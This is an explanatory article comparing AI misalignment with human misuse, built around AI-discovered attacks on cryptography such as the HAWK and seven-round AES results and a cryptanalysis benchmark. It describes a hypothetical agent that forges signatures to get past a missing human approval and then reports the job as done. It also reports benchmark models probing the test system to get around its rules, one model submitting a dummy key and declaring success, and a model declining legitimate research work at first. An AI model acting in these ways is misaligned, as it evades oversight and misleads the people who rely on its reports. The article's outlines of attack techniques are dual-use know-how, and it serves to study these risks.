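# Is the greater threat from AI its own motivation or human misuse? The case of automated attacks on cryptography

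## What does it mean to compare AI motivation with human misuse?

Capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm in two ways. People could use an obedient system to hurt others, which researchers call misuse. A system could also pursue goals that neither its developers nor its users intended, which they call misalignment. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which is the greater threat, and the answer affects what they fund and regulate. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves where software came from, is a concrete case for examining the question. In 2026, AI models weakened a signature scheme then under review for standardisation, and AI companies reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

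### One forgery, two causes

Before a phone, car or hospital pump installs an update, it checks a digital signature, a short string of data that only someone with the manufacturer's secret key should be able to produce. If an AI system found a way to produce valid signatures without that key, anyone with the method could install any program on every device that relies on the same check. Updates can cause widespread damage even by accident. *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes how a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel surgery and stopped bank transactions, at a cost of more than 5 billion dollars.

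In one version of the story, a criminal group wants the forgery. The group gives the system the manufacturer's public documentation, describes the job as security research, and receives a working method. It uses the method to sign ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sends it out as an update. The system does what its users ask at every step, and the users supply the purpose and plan the harm.

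In the other version, there is no criminal. A company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as code, files and networks, to update ten thousand old devices by Friday. The manufacturer's signing server rejects the new software because a human reviewer has not approved it. The agent looks for another way to finish, finds the weakness in the signature algorithm, signs the software itself and reports the job as done. Nobody asked for a forgery, and both the company and the AI's developer would have forbidden one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a similar case. Training rewards a coding system for the number of its changes that go live. Its developers wanted good code, but the system acquires the goal of getting changes live, and it slips in a flaw that later lets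 it release code without oversight.

The mathematics is the same in both versions, and the devices would process the forged signatures the same way. But the goal of forging them came from the criminals in one version and from the agent in the other, and that difference determines which precautions could have worked. Checking customers' identities might have stopped the criminals, but the agent's customer was a respectable company with an ordinary job to do. Narrower permissions, or training the agent to stop when an approval was missing, might have stopped the agent but would have done little about a gang that wanted the forgery and approved every step.

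### The terms

Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. "AI motivation" means whatever a system is disposed to pursue, judged by its behaviour, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise define worrying capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming subjective experience, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey to which more than 100 experts contributed.

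They also distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to use a capability against people's intentions. This matters for the comparison because the two threats require different conditions. A system that can forge signatures is dangerous in a criminal's hands whatever its own dispositions. To be dangerous unprompted, the same system must also tend to use that ability in ways nobody wanted, and its operators must have given it enough access and permission to act.

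Two further kinds of harm fit neither description. An accident is harm that no person or system aimed at. If the agent had installed a properly signed but outdated file and the devices had stopped working, that would be an accident. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions, without one bad actor or one faulty system. For example, every manufacturer might know that its signature algorithm is ageing but keep it, because replacing it would delay the next product and none wants to be the only one delayed. The forgery then succeeds partly because of competition between firms that each acted reasonably from their own point of view.

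### How published classifications draw the lines

Writers on AI risk long divided it into two categories, misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the danger would have been much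 the same even if any single person had behaved differently.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by type of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, an "AI race" between companies or states has a structural one, and organisational failures have an accidental one. The fourth category, "rogue AIs", has a cause internal to the system, such as a flawed objective pursued to an extreme or a goal that drifts over time. The table compares this scheme with the other three, and its last column applies each of them to the agent that forged a signature without being asked.

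| Classification | Categories | What separates them | The agent's forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, structure | Whether changing one person's behaviour would much reduce the danger | Accident |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Type of cause | Rogue AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Which actor, if any, has bad intent | Misalignment |
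| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Deliberate harm, system failure, or effects of wide deployment | Malfunction |

The schemes differ most in where they put a system with its own goals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, so the forging agent falls in the same category as a car that misreads the road. Bengio and colleagues likewise class loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction, along with fabricated facts and faulty code. Hendrycks and colleagues give such systems their own category because they may resist attempts to contain them, whereas an oil spill is hard to clean up but does not resist. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes for a similar reason. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged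 release, works well against mistakes, but a system that works against its overseers requires other measures. Separating misalignment from other failures is more useful for this comparison, because a reader can learn very little about misalignment from a count of "accidents" that mixes crashed cars with deceptive agents.

Even so, their boundary is looser than it first appears. They define misalignment as a system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, but they count a system as "knowing" whenever the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't state that reason. A loan-scoring model that disproportionately rejects minority applicants therefore counts as misaligned, though nobody would say it was planning harm.

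Definitions also differ on whose intention counts. For Shah and colleagues, misuse is a user causing harm against the developer's intent. Read literally, that excludes a developer, or a government with its own laboratory, that builds a system to attack someone. Hendrycks and colleagues include states that use AI for censorship and surveillance, and the definition of misuse adopted above covers any person who intends the harm. The same difficulty arises with misalignment. For Bengio and colleagues, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. An agent that forges signatures on its owner's orders is then aligned with its owner and misaligned with everyone else. Under the narrower definition used here, it is clearly a case of misuse.

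If a person deliberately releases an uncontrolled agent, two analysts could agree on every detail of the event and still classify it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues list such releases under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control as a type of malfunction, and their discussion of it includes people who direct a system to undermine human control.

Competition is also classified differently across these accounts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put it at the core of structural risk. Shah and colleagues recognise structural risk as a category but leave it out of scope because an AI developer can do little about it alone. For Bengio and colleagues, "systemic risks" are mainly effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices, and they treat competitive pressure as a reason companies might cut safeguards. People also disagree about how much blame these terms imply.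 One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that much of the danger lies in negligent events, which nobody intends but which the word "accident" seems to excuse. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that "accident" does carry blame when a company releases a product, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault.

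None of these authors treats the categories as mutually exclusive. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its own parameters out of the company, which is both misuse and misalignment. Such cases may weaken the distinction, but the definitions are clear enough to ask which threat is greater, provided that "greater" has a fixed meaning.

### Four senses of "greater"

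One threat can be greater than another because it is more likely, would do more damage, will arrive sooner or is harder to prevent. Two people who agree about all the facts can therefore seem to contradict each other if they mean different things by "greater".

A less likely threat can be the greater risk, because risk, as Bengio and colleagues define it, combines likelihood and severity. As an invented example, suppose criminals have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing 10 billion dollars of damage with forged updates, and an uncontrolled AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing 10 trillion. The criminal attack is a hundred times more likely, but its expected cost is 1 billion dollars a year, against 10 billion for the uncontrolled system. A police chief and an insurer could reasonably rank these threats differently, and comparing expected costs does not settle the matter for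 anyone who thinks that some losses, such as human extinction, cannot be measured in money.

What counts as evidence also depends on how severe a harm the writer has in mind. Shah and colleagues consider only harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they judge mistakes much less likely to cause it than misuse or misalignment. That judgment does not extend to everyday harm, where mistakes may well be the most common cause.

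Comparing likelihoods also requires a baseline. Criminals stole signing keys and hid malware in updates before AI could help them, so only the increase in such crimes should be attributed to AI. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning how much a model's release raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. There is no comparable history to subtract for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Counting every AI-assisted crime therefore overstates the risk AI adds through misuse, unless the count is adjusted for an estimate of how many would have happened anyway.

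Timing causes perhaps the most confusion. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations, while AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. This shows that misuse came first, but it is weak evidence about which threat will be worse, especially because the same report found that the length of task AI agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Each threat can also arise at more than one time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that society might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time and then suffer it later, once the systems, institutions or people involved have changed.

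For anyone with a budget to allocate, the most important sense of "greater threat" is the one that is harder to prevent, and the sources give reasons on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues think that social as well as technical measures can reduce malicious use, while controlling AI systems depends more on technical work. Shah and colleagues are unsure how hard that technical work will be. Current training methods might be largely sufficient, or it might be impossible to effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that when many people have a dangerous capability, one of them is enough to cause a disaster, so efforts to prevent misuse have to work against all of them.

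The two problems also interact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for making systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the forgery story, a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what the criminal group wants. They argue that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until developers have them, a measure that helps prevent one threat may make the other harder to prevent.

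### The cryptography behind the example

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most common symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001 and now protects stored files, wireless networks and most web traffic. AES takes data in 16-byte blocks and repeats a scrambling step, called a round, ten times for a 128-bit key and fourteen times for a 256-bit key.

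In symmetric cryptography, both parties must share the key beforehand, which is awkward for strangers. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each party a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. A manufacturer's computer uses a hash function to reduce an update to a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature. The device receiving the update computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

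All of this depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in reverse. In RSA, the easy direction is multiplying two very large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover the primes from the product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the easy direction is adding a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker who sees the starting point and the end point has to work out that number. Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys and provide similar security.

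Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat such algorithms. Cryptanalysts measure an attack by the number of basic operations it needs, written as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. An attack needing 2^64 operations, or about 18 billion billion, would take about 585 years on one processor core performing a billion operations a second. A million such cores would finish in about five hours, but they would need 38 years for 2^80 operations and 40 million years for 2^100. Trying every possible 128-bit AES key requires 2^128 operations, which would take them about 10 million billion years.

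These figures are optimistic for the attacker, since a single "operation" often takes longer than a billionth of a second and some attacks need more memory than anyone owns. They still help readers interpret headlines about a "broken" algorithm. An attack that reduces the work from 2^128 to 2^100 operations is a real discovery but leaves users safe for now, while one that reduces it from 2^80 to 2^64 shortens decades of computing to an afternoon.

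Researchers often begin with a reduced-round cipher, a weakened version that repeats the scrambling step fewer times. By 2013 they had attacks on seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, with a complexity just under 2^100. Researchers use such results to measure the safety margin, though the results don't directly threaten anyone. If a series of attacks each reached one more round, that would be a reason to start planning a replacement.

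A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve systems, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994. The known quantum attacks on AES are far weaker. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures, and continued to review other signature schemes. Two of the three are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. A typical hard problem is to find the grid point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself, given only a set of long, skewed steps that define the grid. This is easy in two dimensions, but in several hundred, the time the best known methods take grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lattice schemes have had less scrutiny than RSA,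 which dates from 1977, so an unexpected shortcut is more conceivable.

News reports tend to merge implementation flaws with mathematical weaknesses. An implementation flaw is a mistake in the software that carries out an algorithm. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, for example, was a missing length check in a widely used program library that let outsiders read a server's memory. A patch corrected it without changing the algorithms. A mathematical weakness is in the algorithm itself, so every system that uses the algorithm shares it. In 2004, cryptographers showed how to construct two different files with the same fingerprint under the hash function MD5. No patch to MD5 could fix this, so its users had to move to another function, and many took years. Crypto-agility is the ability to make such a change quickly, without rebuilding the surrounding system.

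### Why cryptography suits the comparison

Most claims about dangerous AI abilities are hard to verify. Nobody will release a pathogen, for example, to see whether a model's instructions work. But a program can check in a fraction of a second whether a device would accept a forged signature, so outsiders can test a claimed attack without trusting whoever found it. If an attack would require 2^100 operations, they cannot run it in full, but they can try it on a smaller version of the algorithm and examine the argument that it would also work on the full version.

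Automatic checking also suits the way developers train models. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves a model by rewarding outputs that meet an objective criterion, such as a correct proof. Cryptanalysis has many such criteria, which is a reason to expect earlier progress there than in fields where success takes months to judge. However, an automatic check tests only whether a forgery works, not whether anyone authorised it. This matters for misalignment because training that rewards forgeries just for working gives a system no reason to stop where the agent in the story should have stopped.

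A mathematical weakness can also affect an unusually large number of products. A practical way to forge signatures under a common algorithm exposes every product that accepts them, including products whose makers made no mistake. A single discovery could therefore lead to severe harm, whether a criminal or an AI agent uses it.

Finally, the same finding is useful to both defenders and attackers. A standards body checking a scheme for weaknesses before approving it and a thief hoping to exploit one before the scheme is replaced could give an AI system the same request, word for word. Shah and colleagues aim to block harmful uses of such dual-use capabilities while still allowing beneficial ones, which requires some sign of the user's intent. In cryptanalysis, that sign is often missing from both the request and the answer, and appears only in what a person or agent does with the result.

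## How have AI models found attacks on cryptographic algorithms?

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. The first weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The second was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither put any working system at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the other attack does not work on full AES.

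Mythos had already found implementation flaws in several widely used cryptographic libraries. The July attacks exploit mathematical weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

They also differ from earlier uses of machine learning in cryptanalysis, as the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026) explains in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. In the older approach, researchers trained a neural network on samples of scrambled data and used it to try to recover a key. A language model such as Mythos works on the algorithm instead of the data. It reads published attacks, proposes variations and writes programs to test them.

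### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK's designers introduced it in 2022. Its signatures are only 555 bytes, and signing needs only whole-number arithmetic, which makes the scheme fast and easier to build into small devices. HAWK reached the third round of NIST's competition on 14 May 2026 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). It was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates. In its report on the previous round, NIST asked researchers to look more closely at the mathematical problem that HAWK's security depends on.

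That problem starts from the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. A HAWK secret key is a set of skewed steps that generates this grid. The public key gives only the lengths of the steps and the angles between them. Anyone who can use those to find a matching set of steps on the grid can sign in the owner's name. Cryptographers call finding such a set the lattice isomorphism problem.

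An automorphism is a symmetry of a lattice, a movement that puts every lattice point onto a lattice point and preserves all distances. A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that knowing any other symmetry would help, because the attacker could then work in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions. The number of operations an attack needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. An attack that needed 2^100 operations would need about 2^50. But nobody knew of such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

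*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes an attack that Mythos found. The entries of a HAWK secret key are polynomials with n coefficients, where n is 256 for the smallest version, HAWK-256. Reversing the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient produces an altered copy of the key. The attack looks for the matrix that turns the original key into the altered one. An attacker can't calculate this matrix directly without the secret key, but it must satisfy a set of linear equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The whole-number solutions to those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original lattice, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors.

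The second step is to find those shortest vectors. The new lattice is almost a plain grid, and in 2023 the cryptographer Léo Ducas published a method for lattices of that shape, which breaks the search into smaller ones. For HAWK-256, each smaller search has 129 dimensions, compared with 257 if Ducas's method were applied directly to the original lattice.

This produces 258 candidates. The third step checks whether their entries are odd or even, which leaves two, a matrix and its negative. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns that matrix into a working key.

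Saarinen points out that HAWK's team already knew most of these ingredients. Ducas and Pulles had both helped design the scheme. Earlier attacks had used complex conjugation, a different symmetry of the polynomials. The new step was to try the sign reversal instead.

### How much weaker HAWK became

Anthropic estimates that recovering a HAWK-256 key takes 2^38 operations, down from 2^64, a reduction by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, one processor core would need less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The demonstration took a few hours on a server because each operation in these estimates takes longer than a billionth of a second.

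The exact ratio is open to question. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary on the announcement, notes that the pair of figures does not appear in the technical paper's table of computational work. In that table, the work for each search falls from 2^62 to 2^38 under one way of counting and from 2^74 to 2^52 under another. Those figures would make the improvement a factor of about 17 million or 4 million.

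HAWK-256 was a small version meant for testing attacks. For the larger versions, Straznickas and Weis calculate that the number of operations needed falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. A million cores, each performing a billion operations a second, would still need about 10 billion years to perform 2^108 operations. These limits are cautious. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* takes less cautious estimates from the same paper, 2^81 and 2^147. Their exponents are close to half the original ones, which fits Anthropic's description of the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size.

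The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys would defeat it. Doubling the key size roughly squares the attacker's work. If the work grew only with the cube of the key size, doubling the key would make it just eight times greater, and faster computers would soon make up the difference. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling its keys, but that would have made it slower and bulkier, leaving it little advantage over its rivals. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, or against lattice cryptography in general.

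Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. According to Saarinen, they withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication, and NIST confirms the withdrawal on its competition page. There is good outside evidence for the attack. The designers helped to check it, and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that the cryptographer Daniel Apon said within hours of the announcement that he had verified it independently. Anyone can run the published code to see whether it recovers a key.

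### Seven rounds of AES

The second attack applies to AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. It improves on a family of "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, which approach the middle of the cipher from both ends. The attacker first works out how the middle rounds can behave and stores the possibilities in a table. The attacker then guesses the few bytes of the key that control the outer rounds, uses each guess to strip those rounds away, and looks up the result in the table. A wrong guess almost never matches an entry. The table requires a great deal of memory, but it saves the attacker from recalculating the middle rounds for every guess.

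The best earlier attack of this kind, from 2013, required guessing nine bytes of key material. A byte has 256 possible values, so each extra byte multiplies the number of guesses by 256. Mythos devised a new way to summarise the data before looking it up. The resulting fingerprint is the same whatever the value of one of the nine bytes, so the attacker does not have to guess that byte. Mythos named the technique the Möbius Bridge.

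The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, so the saving isn't simply a factor of 256. At first each fingerprint required about 2^19 (roughly half a million) table lookups, which would have taken more time than it saved. Mythos found several shortcuts that reduced this to about 390. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports, citing the technical paper, that the total running time fell from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how one measures it. Anthropic's claim that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster comes from these figures.

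No one could carry out this attack, because the attacker would have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing under the same key. At 16 bytes a block, that is about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. A machine that encrypted a terabyte every second would need about 20 trillion years.

The amount of data also makes the headline figure misleading. Mythos reduced the computing time, but the attack still needs the 2^105 blocks, which are its largest requirement. The researchers also worked out a version that balances data against time. Its overall complexity falls from 2^99 to about 2^96.3, and this six- or sevenfold improvement is a better measure of how far the attack as a whole advanced.

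Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, doubts even the time saving. He argues that the speed-up is only theoretical, because nobody can run 2^89 operations, and that it might shrink once someone works out every detail. Anthropic consulted academics about both findings, but outsiders can't test the AES attack by running it, as they can the HAWK attack.

### Smaller results on other ciphers

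Anthropic also described several unfinished results. The most striking is an attack on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices with little computing power. LEA has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, about 17 gigabytes of data, and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer.

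Mythos found a practical attack on six of Serpent-128's 32 rounds. The published attack needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic also reported less than tenfold improvements in attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

Anthropic released no papers on these results with the announcement, so the only support for them was the company's word. The LEA claim is easier to believe than the AES one because the attack can be run from start to finish, so the researchers could pick a random key and watch the program recover it. But they had not yet established exactly how much data the attack needs, or why some keys are harder to recover than others. Success against 13 rounds also doesn't mean that a successful attack on 24 is close, since each added round can make an attack enormously harder.

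### What the people contributed

One Anthropic researcher worked with Mythos on HAWK for about a week. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and by Anthropic's account gave mainly project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy considered the decisive idea but rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages, both concluded that they had an attack. Finding and verifying it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

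The AES attack cost about the same, but Claude first declined to try, writing at the end of its early runs that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and need "a good amount of prompting". Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own team of agents, telling them to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds of AES. The researcher asked why it wasn't attempting seven.

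Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages. When the agents went back to looking for simple attacks, the researcher told Claude to work like a top researcher and find new ones. The researcher then rejected Claude's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and finally asked for "proper research" instead of easy results. The Möbius Bridge came three days later. By the time the attack reached its published form, Claude had produced about a billion tokens (words and fragments of words).

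These messages contained no cryptanalysis. But the researcher chose the target, stopped the model from abandoning it and decided what would count as success, and those choices matter in judging whose goal the attack served. The initial refusal may have depended on the particular session. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* notes that Claude started on the problem at once in the reasoning log that Anthropic published, which came from another session.

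Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic staff spent several hundred hours in total learning enough cryptography to validate the claim and write the paper. An expert would presumably have needed less time, although few experts work on this kind of attack.

Anthropic concluded that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Green was impressed but more reserved. He thinks that models can now understand existing attacks, combine them and extend them without detailed guidance, and he considers the attack on HAWK meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. But the attack applied existing tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He expects serious progress against symmetric ciphers such as AES to require a kind of new insight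 that he has not yet seen.

### A test across 191 algorithms

Two successes chosen for publication are little evidence of how often models fail. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic built with academic partners, provides better evidence. It tested five models on 191 algorithms, most of them past entries in NIST competitions. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic.

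Each task gives an AI agent an algorithm's source code and a game to win, such as recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and responds only to queries the rules allow. The agent has two hours to write an attack script, which the benchmark then runs against fresh keys. In games that can be won half the time by guessing, the script must win at least 17 times out of 20, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

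Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the algorithms. They had not done so for the other 142, except for four whose known attacks ran too slowly for the test. For each of these 142, the benchmark therefore includes the original algorithm and easy, medium and hard versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds. The table shows how many of the 49 each model solved, and the percentage of the 142 it solved in each version. An algorithm counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of two attempts.

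| Model | Practical attack known (tasks solved) | No practical attack known: easy version (%) | Medium version (%) | Hard version (%) | Full strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 of 49 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 49 | 19.3 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 49 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 of 49 | 22.1 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
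| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 of 49 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

The last column covers 14 different schemes that the five models broke at full strength, but only two of them had real flaws in their design. Ten fell to bugs in the sample code that their designers had submitted, and the other two to gaps in the written specification.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme from NIST's competition to find encryption for small devices. When a message and its accompanying data are both empty, one version of SpoC skips its first scrambling step. An attacker who requests two carefully chosen encryptions can work out the scheme's entire internal state and run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Both models used the same two requests.

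The other was KINDI, a method for agreeing on keys. Its designers had left out a standard safety check because they had published a proof that KINDI didn't need it. The proof was wrong, and Mythos 5 used the omission to recover the secret key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw. Neither scheme became a standard, so the attacks do no practical damage, but both work on the complete algorithm rather than a weakened version.

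Lack of time explained many of the failures. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 tasks with known attacks, up from 42. It also broke at least one version of 75 of the other 142 algorithms, up from 61. In most of the newly solved cases, it had found the weakness within two hours and needed the extra time to write or run the attack. Most of the extra successes against full-strength versions again exploited bugs in the sample code.

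Nearly all of the benchmark's 49 known attacks are public, so a model may succeed by recalling an attack from its training data. To test for this, the researchers used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Others published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. The researchers varied how much data a model could collect about the secret. Four of the six models recovered the secret under at least one of the more generous limits, and two of these used a shortcut that is not in the published paper. None of the six rediscovered the paper's central method, and none succeeded under the two strictest limits. So the models can do more than recall known attacks, but they showed limited originality in the one case where the attack was published after their training data ended.

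Progress has nevertheless been fast. Earlier tests of language models often used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which cryptanalysts had broken by the nineteenth century. On the 49 real algorithms with known attacks, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none and Sonnet 4.5 solved nine. Haiku often submitted an all-zero key and declared the task complete. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the results early but "definitely something to watch".

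The models' behaviour on tasks they could not solve is also relevant to misalignment. After judging a full-strength algorithm secure, most models spent the remaining time probing the test system for a way around its rules. GPT-5.5 was the most aggressive, running hundreds of scripted attempts at a time. Opus 4.8 generally tested a real attack and then admitted that it had failed.

### Attacks from other groups

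A preprint dated 17 July described an attack on HAWK separate from Anthropic's. The researcher Hengyi Luo later wrote on NIST's discussion forum that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had produced it with minimal guidance. This attack is weaker, leading to searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. In late July the HAWK team was still checking it. If it holds up, two companies' models found different weaknesses in the same scheme within weeks of each other.

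Saarinen used AI to attack McEliece, an encryption scheme built on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published a series of McEliece challenges with cash prizes. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest challenge solved was number 83. Saarinen's method, which came out of his experiments with AI, solved five harder ones, including number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. He published the recovered keys so others can check them.

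The challenge numbers exaggerate the achievement, though, because they measure resistance to brute force. Saarinen's program took four and a half hours on a large server to solve challenge 129, far longer than it took to solve challenge 252. His method works only for particular settings and does not break Classic McEliece, the standardised version.

The largest set of results comes from a mainly Chinese academic team. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia et al., 2026) reports thirteen practical attacks by teams of AI agents on shortened versions of Keccak, the algorithm behind the SHA-3 hash standard, and on hash functions built from AES. One attack solved a public challenge, open since 2011, to find a collision (two messages with the same hash) in six-round Keccak. Another, run on a laptop, found a collision in a seven-round hash based on AES, under rules that let the attacker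 choose part of the starting state. The attacks do not break full SHA-3, which has 24 rounds, or full AES.

The team published the colliding messages, and a short program can confirm in a fraction of a second that they collide. The team's account of how independently the agents worked is harder to check. They report that running the models cost under $1,000 for all thirteen attacks, a hundredth of what Anthropic spent on one attack, but this figure excludes server time for the heaviest calculations.

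Liu and colleagues used both open-weight and commercial models, and found the open-weight ones more reliable because commercial safeguards kept interrupting the work. Since they used both kinds, their results don't show that open-weight models alone would have been enough. Fluri and colleagues also ran into safeguards, and could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the benchmark.

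People without specialist training can now use AI to look for attacks too. Lukasz Olejnik, who describes his background as IT law rather than lattice mathematics, uses AI to generate ideas for attacks, tests them and discards most. He says he found a failure in a newly published encryption scheme on the day he began examining it.

### False results

Models also produce attacks that don't work. Green writes that they are good at finding real results but "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". If an attack runs in a few hours, researchers can test it by running the code. A claim to have reduced 2^99 operations to 2^90 can't be tested this way, because 2^90 operations are too many to run, and it may depend on one wrong step in dozens of pages of argument.

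Liu and colleagues describe two opposite ways models go wrong. A model may give up too early because an earlier paper described an approach as blocked, even if the obstacle applied only to one version of it. Anthropic's first AES runs ended in much the same way. A model may also carry on but make subtle mistakes, such as miscounting how many values an attacker is free to choose or overlooking some of the resources an attack needs.

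The team used separate AI "referees" to catch mistakes. Each received the claim and its evidence but none of the preceding discussion, and had to rebuild the checks from scratch. In one case, the referees found that a search would produce false matches if it drew on too small a pool of starting points. In another, they noticed that a calculation had silently excluded the all-zero starting value. The team also made its agents break a smaller version of each target first, so that a working attack would test the theory before anyone relied on it for a larger version.

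When the agents concluded that six-round Keccak was out of reach, a human lied to keep them working, saying "I know someone has already solved it" when nobody had. The agents then questioned an assumption they had been making about the input, which led to the attack. The researchers later replaced such false statements with general encouragement and fresh agents that had not seen the earlier failures. The episode illustrates how strongly a model's persistence can depend on what a person tells it, even when it is false.

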